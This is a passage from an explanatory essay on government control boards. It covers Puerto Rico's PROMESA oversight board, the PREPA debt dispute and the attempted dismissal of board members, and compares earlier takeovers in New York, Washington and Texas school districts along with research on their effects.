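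The available figures also do not show how much of the budget improvement came from the board. The board says the deficit has been zero since it began its work, but the government made almost no payments on its main bonds between 2016 and 2022, while federal aid was paying for much of the recovery. The board's spending controls probably helped too, because earlier governments had overspent in years when money was coming in.

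Forecasts for the longer term are worse. The board's plans before the restructuring showed deficits returning from 2036, even though they assumed reforms would raise growth. Some of those reforms, such as changes to labour law, were beyond the board's powers. Bond Case Briefs pointed out that debt payments were the only fixed item in the budget, so residents would bear the risk if growth fell short. If growth is better than expected, creditors share in the gain through the securities they received. The board replies that deficits so far ahead are a reason for the government to carry out the reforms. Puerto Rico has also adopted a debt policy that limits payments on tax-supported debt to 7.94 percent of revenue.

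### Cuts, fees and public opinion

José Caraballo Cueto, an economist at the University of Puerto Rico, told WLRN that his university took the largest cut, about half of its government funding. Students went on strike for about two months in 2017 over the planned cuts. Municipal governments took the second-largest cut, although their workers are usually the first to rescue people after a hurricane.

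The government also closed about a third of the public schools. Caraballo Cueto says he cannot find the promised savings, because the education department spends about as much as before on fewer schools. Enrolment had been falling, so some closures would have made sense under any government. Total spending also includes temporary federal pandemic money, which makes it hard to tell what the closures saved.

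Lawyers and consultants have cost Puerto Rico more than $2 billion. When Congress was considering the law, the federal estimate was less than $400 million. Long court battles with creditors explain part of that, but the island had no say over the board's costs. Caraballo Cueto suggested that well-paid people have little reason to close the board. Its members are unpaid, so his point applies only to the staff and outside advisers.

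Caraballo Cueto recalls surveys before the board arrived in which about 60 percent of Puerto Ricans supported a federal board, partly because they hoped it would send corrupt politicians to jail. Many accepted the idea because they expected good results and distrusted their own politicians, which is a form of output legitimacy. Two years later, he says, the great majority opposed the board, across the political spectrum, and support had collapsed once the cuts began.

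Opponents call the board *la Junta* and regard it as colonial rule. Washington appointed Puerto Rico's governors until the late 1940s, and many people see the board as a return to that. The board held its first meeting in New York's financial district, and it works mostly in English on an island where most people speak Spanish.

Large May Day marches in 2017 and 2018 targeted the board and its cuts. In the summer of 2019, hundreds of thousands of people demanded that Governor Ricardo Rosselló resign after his offensive private chat messages were published, and some chanted that he should take the board with him. Rosselló resigned, but the board remained. In 2024 the pro-independence party's candidate came second in the election for governor with about 31 percent, up from 2 percent for its candidate in 2016. The board explains only part of that gain, because he also had an alliance with another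 party and voters were angry about years of blackouts and corruption.

Even some opponents grant that the debt restructuring went well. One, quoted in Puerto Rico Report's *The Lessons of PROMESA*, called it "largely successful" but said that officials with final authority over public money should answer to the people they govern. The board's main reply is that elected governments caused the bankruptcy and have not yet fixed their habits. *Junta Fiscal vuelve a señalar deficiencias históricas en las finanzas públicas* (Montalbán, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the board again criticised how the government handles public funds. Observers interviewed for *PROMESA at 10* (Slavin, 2026), a trade newspaper article, broadly agreed that debt and budgets had improved but the island's political culture had not.

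### When the board will leave

PROMESA has a clearer exit condition than Michigan's law. The board ends when it certifies that two things have happened:

- Puerto Rico can borrow at reasonable interest rates, for both short and long terms.
- For at least four years in a row, the government has prepared its budgets under modified accrual accounting and has not spent more than its revenue.

Modified accrual accounting records a bill when the government incurs it, not when it pays. If an agency receives $10 million of supplies in June and pays in July, cash accounts leave the cost out of the fiscal year that ended in June, while modified accrual accounts include it. Greece met its 2010 deficit target partly by leaving bills unpaid, and modified accrual accounts would have included those bills.

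Caraballo Cueto argues that Puerto Rico has already passed both tests for ending the board's oversight, but the text of the law supports the board. Puerto Rico's budgets have balanced on a cash basis since the board began certifying them. However, the act requires accrual accounting for the exit test and does not let the board waive it. Puerto Rico has not tested the bond market either, because it has issued no new tax-supported debt since 2022 except in the restructuring. A fair criticism is that the board oversaw budgets for about eight years before any of them could count towards exit.

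The budget that took effect in July 2025 may have been the first to qualify. A memo for a 2025 U.S. House of Representatives hearing called it a milestone and said that three more had to follow. The governor, the legislature and the board also agreed on the next budget, worth $33.6 billion, in June 2026. But the board is still evaluating whether the two budgets meet the accounting rules (Financial Oversight and Management Board, *Oversight Board Certifies Fiscal Year 2027 Commonwealth Budget*, 2026). That same week, the governor and legislature failed to agree on last-minute revisions to the earlier budget, which was about to expire, and the board stepped in (Montalbán, *La Junta Fiscal certifica el presupuesto para el año fiscal 2026*, 2026). The board still considers that budget balanced but says it must wait for the audited accounts (Caro González, *Last minute budget changes wouldn't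 derail the Fiscal Oversight Board's exit*, 2026).

The wait could be long because audited accounts can be years late. Puerto Rico published those for fiscal year 2023 in July 2026, 793 days late, according to González's *Se reduce el déficit acumulado del gobierno* (2026). If the four years started in July 2025, they will end in June 2029. The last year's audited accounts would appear in 2032 if they took as long as those for 2023. The board expects Puerto Rico to regain access to credit markets before the end of fiscal year 2029, according to ION Analytics' *Puerto Rico marks a decade under PROMESA* (2026), and that too depends on timely audits.

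Elected officials and the board therefore share responsibility for the delay. Officials could shorten the board's stay by publishing accounts on time, but have not. The board, however, decides when they have done enough for it to leave, and no federal district court can review its decision. Congress could end the arrangement sooner. The congress.wiki entry *Puerto Rican Peoples Power Restoration Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in March 2026, that would let Puerto Rico's legislature abolish the board after creating a successor.

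## Puerto Rico: the electric utility's debt and the attempt to dismiss the board

The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority, or PREPA, is the last large public body on the island still in bankruptcy. The oversight board filed the case in July 2017 and has not managed to settle it. In August 2025, while the board and the utility's bondholders were deadlocked, President Trump notified six of the board's seven members by email that he had removed them. Puerto Rico's elected government has no power to dismiss the board, and the courts had to decide how much power a president has to do so.

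### What the utility owes and who would pay

PREPA's grid was crumbling after decades of neglect and mismanagement, according to AP's *Private power company countersues Puerto Rico's government as legal woes deepen* (2026). Elected governments and their appointees ran the utility during those decades and left it with about $9 billion of debt, mostly bonds. The central government can repay its bonds from taxes, but PREPA has little income apart from its customers' bills, so customers will pay for any settlement unless somebody else contributes.

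Before the dismissals, the board had offered creditors about $2.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempted Dismissals of Members of Puerto Rico's Financial Oversight and Management Board* (2026). A coalition that said it held about 60 percent of the bonds put the debt at $12 billion, including interest.

Suppose PREPA repaid either $2.6 billion or $12 billion in equal yearly payments over 35 years at 6 percent interest, and spread the cost over sales of 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what the island uses. The smaller sum would take about $180 million a year, or 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the larger about $830 million, or 5.2 cents. A household that uses 400 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $4.50 a month extra in the first case and $21 in the second. A real settlement could instead spare poor households or charge everyone a fixed fee.

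Higher rates also push customers to use less power or buy solar panels. If sales fell by a quarter, the charge needed to repay $12 billion would rise from 5.2 to 6.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and people who could not afford panels would pay most of it.

In 2017 the board rejected a debt settlement that the governor supported, and in 2022 a later governor withdrew from another.

### The 2024 ruling and the bid for a receiver

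The bondholders' contract promises them PREPA's net revenue, the money left after the utility pays its running costs. In 2023 Judge Swain, who oversees the island's bankruptcies, used this promise to value their claim at about $2.4 billion. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, disagreed in June 2024 and issued a revised decision that November. It held that the bondholders had a claim for the full principal, about $8.5 billion, secured on PREPA's present and future net revenue.

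This gave the bondholders a much larger claim but no immediate cash. If PREPA collects $3 billion in a year and spends it all on fuel, repairs and wages, its net revenue is zero and the bondholders receive nothing. If rates rise by one cent per kilowatt-hour and sales hold steady, about $160 million becomes available. The dispute therefore shifted from how much PREPA owed to how much it should charge. In July 2025 the bondholder coalition argued that rates should be high enough to repay the debt.

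The bondholders also wanted a receiver, a court-appointed manager who would control the utility and could seek higher rates to repay them. The district court refused, and in June 2026 the bondholders asked the First Circuit to overturn that decision (Slavin, 2026, *PREPA bondholders appeal order blocking receiver*). If they win, a manager acting for creditors could run a public utility whose budget an appointed board already controls.

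### Six dismissals by email

At a House subcommittee hearing in July 2025, members of Congress argued over the board's spending and its fight with the bondholders. CBS News reported that Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist, wrote on X the next day that Trump had the power to fire the board's members.

On 1 August a White House personnel official emailed five of the board's members to say that their positions were "terminated effective immediately". The emails gave no reason. Andrew Biggs, a pensions expert whom a Republican leader had nominated, publicly thanked his dismissed colleagues on 11 August and received the same email two days later. The only remaining member was John Nixon, who had been Michigan's budget director under Governor Snyder.

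The dismissals stalled the bankruptcy almost immediately. Judge Swain suspended a deadline and asked the board who its members were, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Puerto Rico Board Firings Entangle Prepa Bankruptcy Dispute* (2025). The board, at the bondholders' urging, asked to pause its dispute with them until it had a proper membership. The San Juan Daily Star reported that BlackRock, an asset manager that had agreed to settle, withdrew from its agreement and joined the bondholders who opposed the board's plan.

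It was unclear what Nixon could do alone. PROMESA sets no quorum for meetings, but it requires a majority of the full appointed membership to approve a budget or block a law. The board's bylaws do require a quorum. When five or fewer members remain, the bylaws let a majority of them act, which would allow a sole remaining member to act alone.

Biggs, Arthur González and Betty Rosa sued on 18 September. They argued that Congress had placed the board within Puerto Rico's territorial government, so its members were not part of the executive branch. They warned that if the president could ignore the law and remove them, he could remove any territorial officer the next day.

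On the evening of Friday 26 September, with a hearing set for the following Monday, another personnel official wrote to the three members giving reasons for their dismissals. The official accused them of neglecting their work, running the board inefficiently and failing to carry out its legal purpose, and emphasized how little progress the board had made with PREPA.

### The October 2025 ruling

On 3 October, Judge María Antongiorgi-Jordán of the U.S. District Court for the District of Puerto Rico granted a preliminary injunction in *Gonzalez et al. v. Gor et al* (2025). Such an injunction blocks an action while a lawsuit continues. Some accounts, and the opinion's last paragraph, call it a temporary restraining order, which is a shorter emergency measure. But the judge had converted the hearing into one on a preliminary injunction with both sides' agreement, and she granted that motion.

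PROMESA lets the president remove a board member "only for cause" but does not define the term. The government's lawyers argued that the president could decide for himself what counted as cause, that he did not have to tell the member, and that courts could not review his decision. Antongiorgi-Jordán replied that this would turn "for cause" into "at will". Relying on a 1903 Supreme Court decision, she held that a member was entitled to notice of the reasons and a hearing before removal. She added that this requirement need not stop a president from acting, since President Taft had removed two protected officials in 1913 after an investigation with public hearings.

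The government also said that it gave a reason in August, when an unnamed White House official told the news site Breitbart that the board was inefficient. When the judge asked whether any legal authority supported treating such a remark as notice, the government's lawyer answered, "I don't know." The judge did not decide whether the September letters would have been adequate if they had come in time, because the members had never had a hearing.

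The judge also found that the dismissals probably violated the members' constitutional right to due process. The government argued that nobody can have a property right in an unpaid job, but she held that such a right depends on whether the law limits removal.

The injunction barred the White House personnel director, as well as Nixon and the board's executive director, from treating the three board members as removed or seating anyone in their place. It did not name the president, because courts are reluctant to give a president direct orders. Nixon and the executive director had not opposed the injunction.

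The government appealed on 2 December 2025, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gonzalez v. Gor*. Both sides then agreed to wait for the Supreme Court, which was considering two other dismissals. The Congressional Research Service writes that the plaintiffs appealed, but they had won.

### Slaughter and Cook

The Supreme Court decided both cases on 29 June 2026, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote both majority opinions. Bomboy (2026) summarises them in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

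In *Trump v. Slaughter* the court ruled 6–3 that Trump could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The commission's statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so Congress cannot limit the president's grounds for removing officials who exercise it. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected members of such commissions.

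In *Trump v. Cook* the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud dating from before her appointment, and she had no formal chance to answer the accusation. The Federal Reserve's statute, like PROMESA, allows removal "for cause". Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government's reading would in effect turn that protection into at-will employment. He relied on the statute alone and did not rule on her due process argument. In dissent, Justice Thomas objected that the statute says nothing about notice or a hearing.

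*Slaughter* probably does not apply to Puerto Rico's board. It concerns people who exercise the federal government's executive power, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that the board's members are not officers of the United States because their duties are mainly local. Antongiorgi-Jordán had already reasoned that if the Constitution's rules on appointments do not cover the members, those rules give the president no power to remove them, leaving only the limited power in PROMESA. The government's lawyers did not dispute this. The 2020 ruling, which had let the members serve without Senate confirmation, now also limited the president's power to remove them.

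The point isn't fully settled, since the 2020 case was about appointment and the president does choose the members. Before *Slaughter*, a lawyer warned in Bloomberg Government's *Puerto Rico Board Firings Fuel a National Battle Over Removals* (2025) that the board might become the "next casualty" if the Supreme Court struck down removal protections. To extend *Slaughter* to the board, a court would have to treat its members as federal executive officials, although the Supreme Court has said they are not federal officers.

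*Cook* helps the members more directly, because the two statutes are worded so similarly. Their position is still weaker than Cook's in one respect, because Roberts also appealed to the country's tradition of protecting its central bank from politics, and a ten-year-old fiscal board has no comparable tradition.

*Cook* also leaves a president free to try again with better procedure. In August 2026 the White House told Lisa Cook that Trump was again considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*.

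The Justice Department left itself the same option in Puerto Rico. After the First Circuit sent the case back to Antongiorgi-Jordán on 17 August, the department told her that it did not oppose a permanent injunction against the August 2025 removals, but that it did not read her order as preventing "any future removals of Plaintiffs consistent with law", according to The San Juan Daily Star's *US DOJ tells court it does not oppose permanent injunction*. She made the injunction permanent on 1 September 2026. No court has decided whether inefficiency would count as cause for removal under PROMESA.

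### The case for replacing the board

The White House had a legitimate complaint about spending and delay, and an elected executive might reasonably want new people in charge. The Justice Department told the court that bodies the members supervised had "lavished funds on law firms, advertisers, and consultants", including more than $250 million on PREPA's bankruptcy. That was nearly a tenth of what the board was offering creditors, and after eight years there was still no settlement.

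Some of the island's politicians agreed. Governor Jenniffer González-Colón, a Republican, had said the board should leave immediately, and after the dismissals she promised to work with whoever joined the new board. Former governor Luis Fortuño backed the removal of the three members who had sued (Delgado, 2026, *Luis Fortuño backs Donald Trump's efforts to remove three members*).

However, part of the cost came from the bondholders, who fought the board through two courts and won a larger claim. The White House also told the members its complaint only after they had sued, eight weeks after the first emails. That makes it harder to believe the complaint was why it acted.

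The administration also argues that shielding officials from the president weakens democratic accountability. This is a serious point for most federal agencies, but it has much less force in Puerto Rico, because residents cannot vote for the president who would dismiss the board members.

### The fear that creditors would capture the board

Delgado, a journalist with the newspaper El Nuevo Día, told Connecticut Public (2025) that the main fear on the island was that Trump would appoint only board members who favoured the bondholders.

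Capturing the board would be fairly simple. Under PROMESA, only the board can propose a debt plan for PREPA. New members could drop the board's objections and offer most of what the bondholders claim, which would in effect put bondholders on both sides of the negotiation. Judge Swain would still have to approve the plan, but the board would no longer be arguing for lower payments. Customers would have no vote. The legislature could stop the pension cuts in 2021 because that plan needed a local law, but it might not have the same power over a PREPA settlement.

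The fear that bondholders would help choose a new board led some critics of the existing one to defend it. At the July 2025 hearing Nydia Velázquez, a New York Democrat born in Puerto Rico who had long opposed the board's austerity, described the case as "Golden Tree versus the people of Puerto Rico", referring to GoldenTree, an investment firm that holds PREPA bonds. Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the committee, said it was premature to abolish the board over its spending on consultants and its refusal to meet the bondholders' demands. Ritchie Torres, another New York Democrat, said that the board might be the one institution protecting Puerto Ricans from "a highway robbery", according to PR51st, a site that campaigns for statehood.

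Some evidence suggests that creditors were behind the dismissals. Delgado reports that Trump acted after pressure from conservative activists and a group of PREPA creditors. The main bondholder coalition wanted the bankruptcy paused until new members arrived, and Justin Peterson, a former board member, filed a brief supporting the White House. Party loyalty explains less than Torres suggested when he complained that Trump had fired all the Democratic appointees, because Trump also dismissed two members whom Republican leaders had nominated.

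But if the plan was to install a creditors' majority, Trump would presumably have appointed one. Three of the dismissed members, Cameron McKenzie, Juan Sabater and Luis Ubiñas, did not sue, and the injunction does not protect their seats. A year later, Trump had still not filled them (Delgado, 2026, *Donald Trump leaves three financial Oversight Board seats vacant*).

The vacant seats now matter more than the lawsuit. Under PROMESA, the holders of particular offices in Congress nominate candidates for most seats, whatever their party. The Speaker of the House nominates for McKenzie's seat and the Senate majority leader for Ubiñas's, while the president alone fills Sabater's, so Republicans controlled all three in 2026. The board has four members left, so most decisions need three votes, and the three members who sued have enough. If Trump fills the vacancies, most decisions will need four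 of seven votes, so his three appointees would have to win over only one other member. The terms of the three who sued also expire in 2027.

### The board's new offer

On 30 June 2026, the day after the Supreme Court's rulings, the board offered $3 billion in cash and new bonds to the bondholders who had not settled. AP's *Federal board offers $3B settlement to restructure Puerto Rico power company debt* (2026) reported that this was $1.4 billion more than before, against claims of about $8.5 billion. The offer therefore rose from about 19 to 35 cents on the dollar. The board had not yet said where the money would come from, and residents worried that it would come from their power bills, already among the highest in any US jurisdiction.

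The higher offer is not by itself evidence of capture, because the members who made it were the ones Trump had tried to remove, and the 2024 ruling had already strengthened the bondholders' position. The threat of a board friendlier to bondholders may still have raised the price, so even an unsuccessful attempt to replace the board could cost customers money. Slavin (2026), in *Trump still looking to remove Puerto Rico Oversight Board members*, reported one observer's view that the Justice Department's August filing gave bondholders a reason to hold out for more.

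### The grid operator's contract

While the board and the bondholders argued over PREPA's debt, the elected government was trying to remove the company that runs its grid. LUMA Energy, a consortium of the Canadian company Atco and Quanta Services of Houston, took over transmission and distribution in June 2021. It has a long-term contract and a supplemental one that applies until PREPA's debt is resolved. Both were due to expire in November 2022, when officials extended the supplemental contract by letter. According to Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed the extension, the oversight board also voted for it.

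Outages continued, and González-Colón won the 2024 election for governor after promising to oust LUMA. Her government sued, arguing that the letter had given the company "indefinite control" and had been issued without approvals that local law requires. Because the extension was tied to PREPA's bankruptcy, LUMA stayed in place each year that passed without a settlement.

A federal judge sent the lawsuits back to Puerto Rico's courts in May 2026. The board said that day that the dispute must not interrupt electric service, repairs or the flow of federal money. In *Ruling on Puerto Rico Government vs Luma* (2026), the board added that a 2018 Puerto Rican law and the board's fiscal plan for PREPA both require private operators.

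In November 2026 Puerto Rico's Supreme Court ruled that the extension was null. The board said on 25 November that it was reviewing the ruling (*PR Supreme Court decision on LUMA*, 2026). An elected government had used the island's courts to undo a decision the board had backed, though it took four years and a change of governor.

The ruling may be expensive because LUMA had countersued in June, claiming at least $4.5 billion in damages if it lost the contract. That is 1.5 times the board's latest offer to the bondholders. If LUMA wins even part of it, customers or taxpayers will have another large creditor to pay. González-Colón's government has been talking to mainland power companies about taking over. It can look for a replacement, but it cannot return the grid to public management without a change to the board's fiscal plan.

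## Other control boards and studies of many takeovers

Greece, Flint and Puerto Rico may not be typical, because they are well known partly for how much went wrong there. Defenders of control boards usually point to New York City, which the state put under a board in 1975, and Washington, D.C., which Congress put under one in 1995. Both cities balanced their budgets, were able to borrow again and got their powers back.

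### New York's board

New York's elected government had been borrowing for a decade to cover its running costs when the banks stopped lending to it in spring 1975. *Taking Control* (McMahon 2020), a defence of the board, dates the borrowing to 1965, when Mayor Robert Wagner used bonds to balance his last budget during an economic boom. The Nation's *The Legacy of the 1970s Fiscal Crisis*, a critical account, gives more weight to the loss of factories and middle-class residents. It also blames a state law that made the city pay almost a quarter of the cost of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

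The board that the state created that September had seven voting members, according to the law's text in Justia's *New York State Financial Emergency Act for The City of New York* (2025). The governor chaired it and appointed three members with the state senate's consent. The other three were the mayor, the state comptroller and the city comptroller. The governor and his appointees held a majority, but four of the seven members were elected politicians, and the city's voters had chosen two of them. About two-fifths of the state's people lived in the city, so they also had a large say in who became governor. Flint's residents had a much smaller say in electing the governor who sent their managers, and Puerto Rico's residents cannot vote in presidential elections.

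Each year the city drew up a four-year financial plan, and the board could approve, reject or change it, including its revenue estimates. The board could also block any loan or contract that did not fit the plan. If it neither responded to a contract within 30 days nor extended its review, the contract went ahead. Under the act, the city decided how to divide spending within the total, whereas an emergency manager in Michigan decides both the total and how to divide it. If the plan allowed $12 billion, for example, the board could hold the city to that figure, but the mayor and council chose how much went to hospitals and how much to police.

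In 1976 the board rejected a contract for the city's transit workers. It then announced it would approve pay rises only if savings or new revenue covered the cost. Ed Koch, who became mayor in 1978, publicly called the board an affront to democracy, but McMahon writes that Koch privately credited it with helping him resist the unions. In 1979 Koch openly urged it to pressure the city's hospital and school authorities. He stayed in office and still made most of his own decisions, and he could blame the board for the unpopular ones.

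New York City balanced its budget under standard accounting rules in 1981, a year early, helped by double-digit inflation that raised its tax receipts. The board would keep its vetoes until the city had no federally guaranteed debt left, had balanced three budgets in a row, and had shown it could borrow from the public. The city met all three conditions in 1986, when it paid off the last of $1.65 billion in federally guaranteed bonds.

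The board still reviews the city's budget every year, and the act that created it is due to expire in the 2030s. For two decades it could also have taken back control if the city ran a deficit of more than $100 million. That power lapsed in 2008, and the board would now have to ask the legislature to act. The board did not use the power after the attacks of September 2001, when the city borrowed to cover a deficit about ten times the limit. McMahon thinks this set a bad precedent, though a governor answerable to the city's voters might reasonably decide not to punish them for a terrorist attack.

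### What New York's cuts cost

Over three years the city lost about 6,000 police officers, 6,000 teachers and 2,500 firefighters. Transit fares went up, and the City University of New York charged tuition for the first time. Residents occupied firehouses to keep them open, and laid-off workers blocked the Brooklyn Bridge.

The historian Kim Phillips-Fein, interviewed by Ott in *Kim Phillips-Fein on Austerity and the Fall of New York*, disputes the idea that budget discipline revived New York. She says that the public workforce shrank by about 20 percent in five years, when crime, unemployment and arson were already rising, and that the cuts made those problems worse. She also objects that decisions about what a city owes its residents passed to people far removed from those residents' lives.

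Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues (2006), in *The impact of New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis*, argue that cuts to health, policing and social services contributed to the city's later epidemics of tuberculosis, HIV and homicide. They estimate that the cuts saved $10 billion, while controlling the epidemics cost more than $59 billion. But the $59 billion is the cost of the epidemics as a whole, and HIV would have hit New York hard under any budget. The cuts would have cost more than they saved only if they caused at least a sixth of that total, which is plausible, but a study of one city cannot establish it.

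Any elected mayor would also have had to make large cuts in 1975, since nobody would lend the city money. The board's critics have a stronger argument about who bore the cuts, because bondholders did much better than City University students.

### Washington's board and the federal rescue

By 1995 Washington had an accumulated deficit of $722 million and junk-rated bonds, and 53,000 residents had left in five years, according to *The D.C. Revitalization Act* (Bouker, 2008). Mismanagement was one cause, but the city also had to pay for services that states normally fund, such as prisons, courts and a large share of Medicaid, and Congress barred it from taxing commuters' income. When Congress restored local self-government in the 1970s, it also transferred $2 billion in unfunded pension obligations to the city. With interest, these had grown to $5 billion by 1997, about as much as the city's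 annual budget.

Congress responded with a five-member board chosen by the president. The board could reject budgets, borrowing, contracts and, in some circumstances, the council's laws. If the mayor or council turned down one of its recommendations, the board could carry it out anyway after consulting committees in Congress. In September 1996, Congress passed an amendment, without any floor debate, that let the board issue any order the mayor or an agency head could issue. Cook describes this change in *Tough Love in the District*, a 1998 law review article that called for giving the board even more power.

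Six weeks later the control board used this power to replace the city's school superintendent and move most of the elected school board's authority to a new group of appointed trustees. In January 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that the control board had exceeded its authority by giving the trustees those powers (Reinhard, 1998, *Ruling Shakes Up D.C. School Management*). Cook points out that the ruling did not stop the control board from running the schools itself.

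The board relied on federal help, rather than cuts, to fix the city's finances. After 20 months it admitted to only "marginal progress", and in December 1996 it published a plan that asked the federal government to take over some of the city's costs. Congress agreed to much of this in 1997, taking on the $5 billion of pension debt, the prisons and the cost of the courts, and paying more of the Medicaid bill. In exchange the city gave up an annual federal payment of $660 million. Bouker puts the transferred costs at more than $1 billion a year, so the city gained at least $340 million a year.

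In return, Senator Lauch Faircloth, who had called the plan a bailout of a badly run city, secured a provision that put nine city departments under the board's control, including fire, public works, corrections and public health. The board could dismiss their heads at will, but the mayor needed its permission to do so. Mayor Marion Barry called this "the rape of democracy", and protesters disrupted the meeting at which the board announced the change.

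This arrangement lasted a little over a year. Alice Rivlin, an economist who became the board's chair in 1998, thought her job was to give the powers back. That November, voters elected as mayor Anthony Williams, who had been the city's first independent chief financial officer, a post Congress created along with the board. Rivlin returned the nine departments soon after the election, and Congress repealed Faircloth's provision in 1999. By choosing Williams, voters gave some approval after the fact to how the city had managed its money since 1995, which voters in Flint and Greece never did for their overseers.

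D.C. Code's *Control periods described* allowed Washington's control board to close once the city had access to credit and had balanced four budgets in a row. Congress later set almost the same condition for Puerto Rico. Washington met its condition with its budgets for 1997 to 2000, and the board closed on 30 September 2001. Mihm (2001), testifying for Congress's audit office in *Oversight in the Post-Control Board Period*, reported that an accumulated deficit of $518 million in 1996 had become a positive balance of more than $465 million by 2000. He credited the board, the elected government, Congress and a strong local economy.

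Washington's control board lasted six and a half years, while Puerto Rico's is still in place after ten. One reason is that Washington published audited accounts each year, while Puerto Rico's are years late. Another is that the federal government permanently took over some of Washington's costs, while Puerto Rico got debt relief and temporary aid. I think the federal takeover of costs helped Washington more than the board's vetoes did. The board still deserves some credit for that help, because many members of Congress would not have sent money to Barry's government without oversight.

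### What Washington's board cost

By the time a departing board member wrote Brookings' *Fixing the District Phase 2*, the city had shed about 10,000 jobs since 1994. The most bitter fight was over D.C. General, the only public hospital. In spring 2001 Mayor Williams wanted to close it and pay private providers to treat its patients. Brizill (2001), in *Testimony to the Committee on Human Services on DC General Hospital*, questioned the financial strength of a company due to get part of the work. The elected council opposed the plan, but the control board pushed it through five months before the board itself closed. In November 2002 the parent company of the private hospital at the centre of the new system filed for bankruptcy.

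People remember the board more kindly than they treated it at the time. Washingtonian (2012) quoted the head of the police union as saying that residents looked back on it fondly and that "even Marion Barry said the board did a good job". The magazine added that no elected official would welcome another one.

### School takeovers and test scores

New York and Washington are cases that people picked because they ended well. In *Evaluating Education Governance* (2022), Beth Schueler and Joshua Bleiberg instead looked for every state takeover of a school district from the late 1980s to 2016. They measured the effect on pupils using 35 takeovers that began between the 2010–11 and 2015–16 school years, according to their later summary, *Do state takeovers of school districts work*.

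The researchers put each state's maths and reading results on a common scale, then used difference-in-differences to compare takeover districts with districts that kept their elected boards. On average, takeovers did not raise scores. English results fell in the first few years, but by the fourth year there was no difference, according to Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows*. Takeovers had no clear effect on maths at any point.

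This comparison is evidence of what takeovers cause only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. They may not have, because states pick districts in crisis. The finding of no gain is too favorable to takeovers if those districts were due to recover anyway, and too harsh if they were getting steadily worse.

Outcomes varied widely around the average. Schueler and Bleiberg's earlier working paper, *Evaluating Education Governance*, found that takeovers did least harm in mostly Latino communities and worked worst where scores were higher to begin with. An earlier study that Schueler co-wrote found large gains in maths in Lawrence, Massachusetts. The University of Virginia's interview with her, *When States Takeover Low-Performing School Districts*, describes such successes as outliers. A governor planning a takeover should therefore expect an effect near zero unless there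 is a specific reason to expect gains like Lawrence's. Pupils' results stayed poor under Detroit's school managers, which looks ordinary by this standard.

*How State Takeovers of School Districts Affect Education Finance, 1990 to 2019* (Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler, 2024) used an event study, which follows each district's finances in the years before and after its takeover. Across more than 100 takeovers, spending rose by nearly $2,000 per pupil within five years, according to Education Week's *State Takeovers of School Districts Still Happen. New Research Questions Their Value* (2024). Majority-Black districts, which states take over most often, rarely received more than a small part of the increase. So where a district's finances improved, the state's money may have helped as much as the state's managers, much as in Washington.

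### Houston and Fort Worth

Texas is running the largest current test of a state takeover. Under a 2015 law, if one school gets failing ratings for five years in a row, the state's education commissioner must close the school or replace the whole district's elected board. Wheatley High School in Houston reached that point in 2019. The state was also investigating the board's trustees, who it said had broken open-meetings rules and interfered with contracts. Lawsuits delayed the takeover until June 2023. Wheatley had earned a C by then, but the commissioner, whom the governor appoints, still replaced the board with nine managers and installed a new superintendent, Mike Miles, in the district of about 190,000 pupils.

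Miles imposed scripted lessons and frequent quizzes in many schools, paid teachers there more, and turned some school libraries into rooms for pupils removed from class. The state gave 56 Houston schools an F in its 2023 ratings and none in its August 2025 ratings. That two-year change is much larger than any average change Schueler and Bleiberg found.

It is too early to call Houston's takeover a success. The ratings are a before-and-after comparison without a matched group of districts, so they don't show that the takeover caused the gains. The state also grades the schools it now runs, just as Michigan both ran and regulated Flint's water system. Many teachers left, and enrolment fell by about a tenth between 2022–23 and autumn 2025. Houston had been losing pupils for years, but it lost them faster after the takeover. If weaker pupils were more likely to leave, average scores would have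 risen without anyone learning more.

Voters had one chance to give an opinion, in November 2024, when the managers asked them to approve $4.4 billion of borrowing, mostly for school buildings. Opponents campaigned with the slogan "no trust, no bond", and about 58 percent of voters rejected it. Some people will have voted against the debt rather than the managers, but Houston had approved the district's previous bond, in 2012, under an elected board. In June 2025 the commissioner extended the takeover to June 2027.

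In October 2025 he announced a second large takeover, of Fort Worth's schools, which have about 70,000 pupils. The school that triggered it had already closed, and his stronger argument was that only about a third of the district's pupils were working at grade level. He planned to install managers in spring 2026, so the first tests after a full school year under them will be in 2027.

Both triggers count years of failure at a single school, so the state could take over a whole district because of a school that had since improved or no longer existed.

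### City finances

There is much less research on cities than on schools. The matched comparison by Singla, Spreen and Shumberger found little sign that appointed managers improved a government's finances more than elected officials did in similar places. The design supports a causal reading, but there were only eight takeovers. With one comparison government for each takeover, a study this small would usually miss an effect smaller than about one standard deviation, a measure of the normal variation between governments. The study can therefore rule out a large improvement but not a modest one.

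Most of the other evidence is weaker. The recoveries of New York, Washington and Detroit are only correlated with the override, because each city also had other help: inflation in New York, federal relief and a strong economy in Washington, and a bankruptcy court in Detroit. The finding that Michigan's takeovers tracked race and reliance on state money better than financial stress is also a correlation, and it concerns which local governments the state took over, not what the managers achieved.

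### Votes, turnout and trust

Takeovers and rescue loans usually bring spending cuts. *The Political Costs of Austerity* (Gabriel, Klein and Pessoa, 2022) examines how spending cuts affected more than 200 European elections. According to a summary from Forum New Economy, the sample covers 124 regions in eight countries between 1980 and 2015.

A region in trouble may cut spending and turn to extreme parties for the same reason, so a simple comparison of regions would not show whether the cuts changed votes. Gabriel and his co-authors therefore used two pieces of information that local politics should not affect. One was a list of national cuts that governments made to reduce their deficits and not in response to the state of the economy. The other was how strongly each region's public spending usually moves with national spending. Suppose a 1 percent national cut usually lowers spending by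 1.5 percent in one region and 0.5 percent in another. If extreme parties gain more in the first region after such a cut, the cut is the likely reason.

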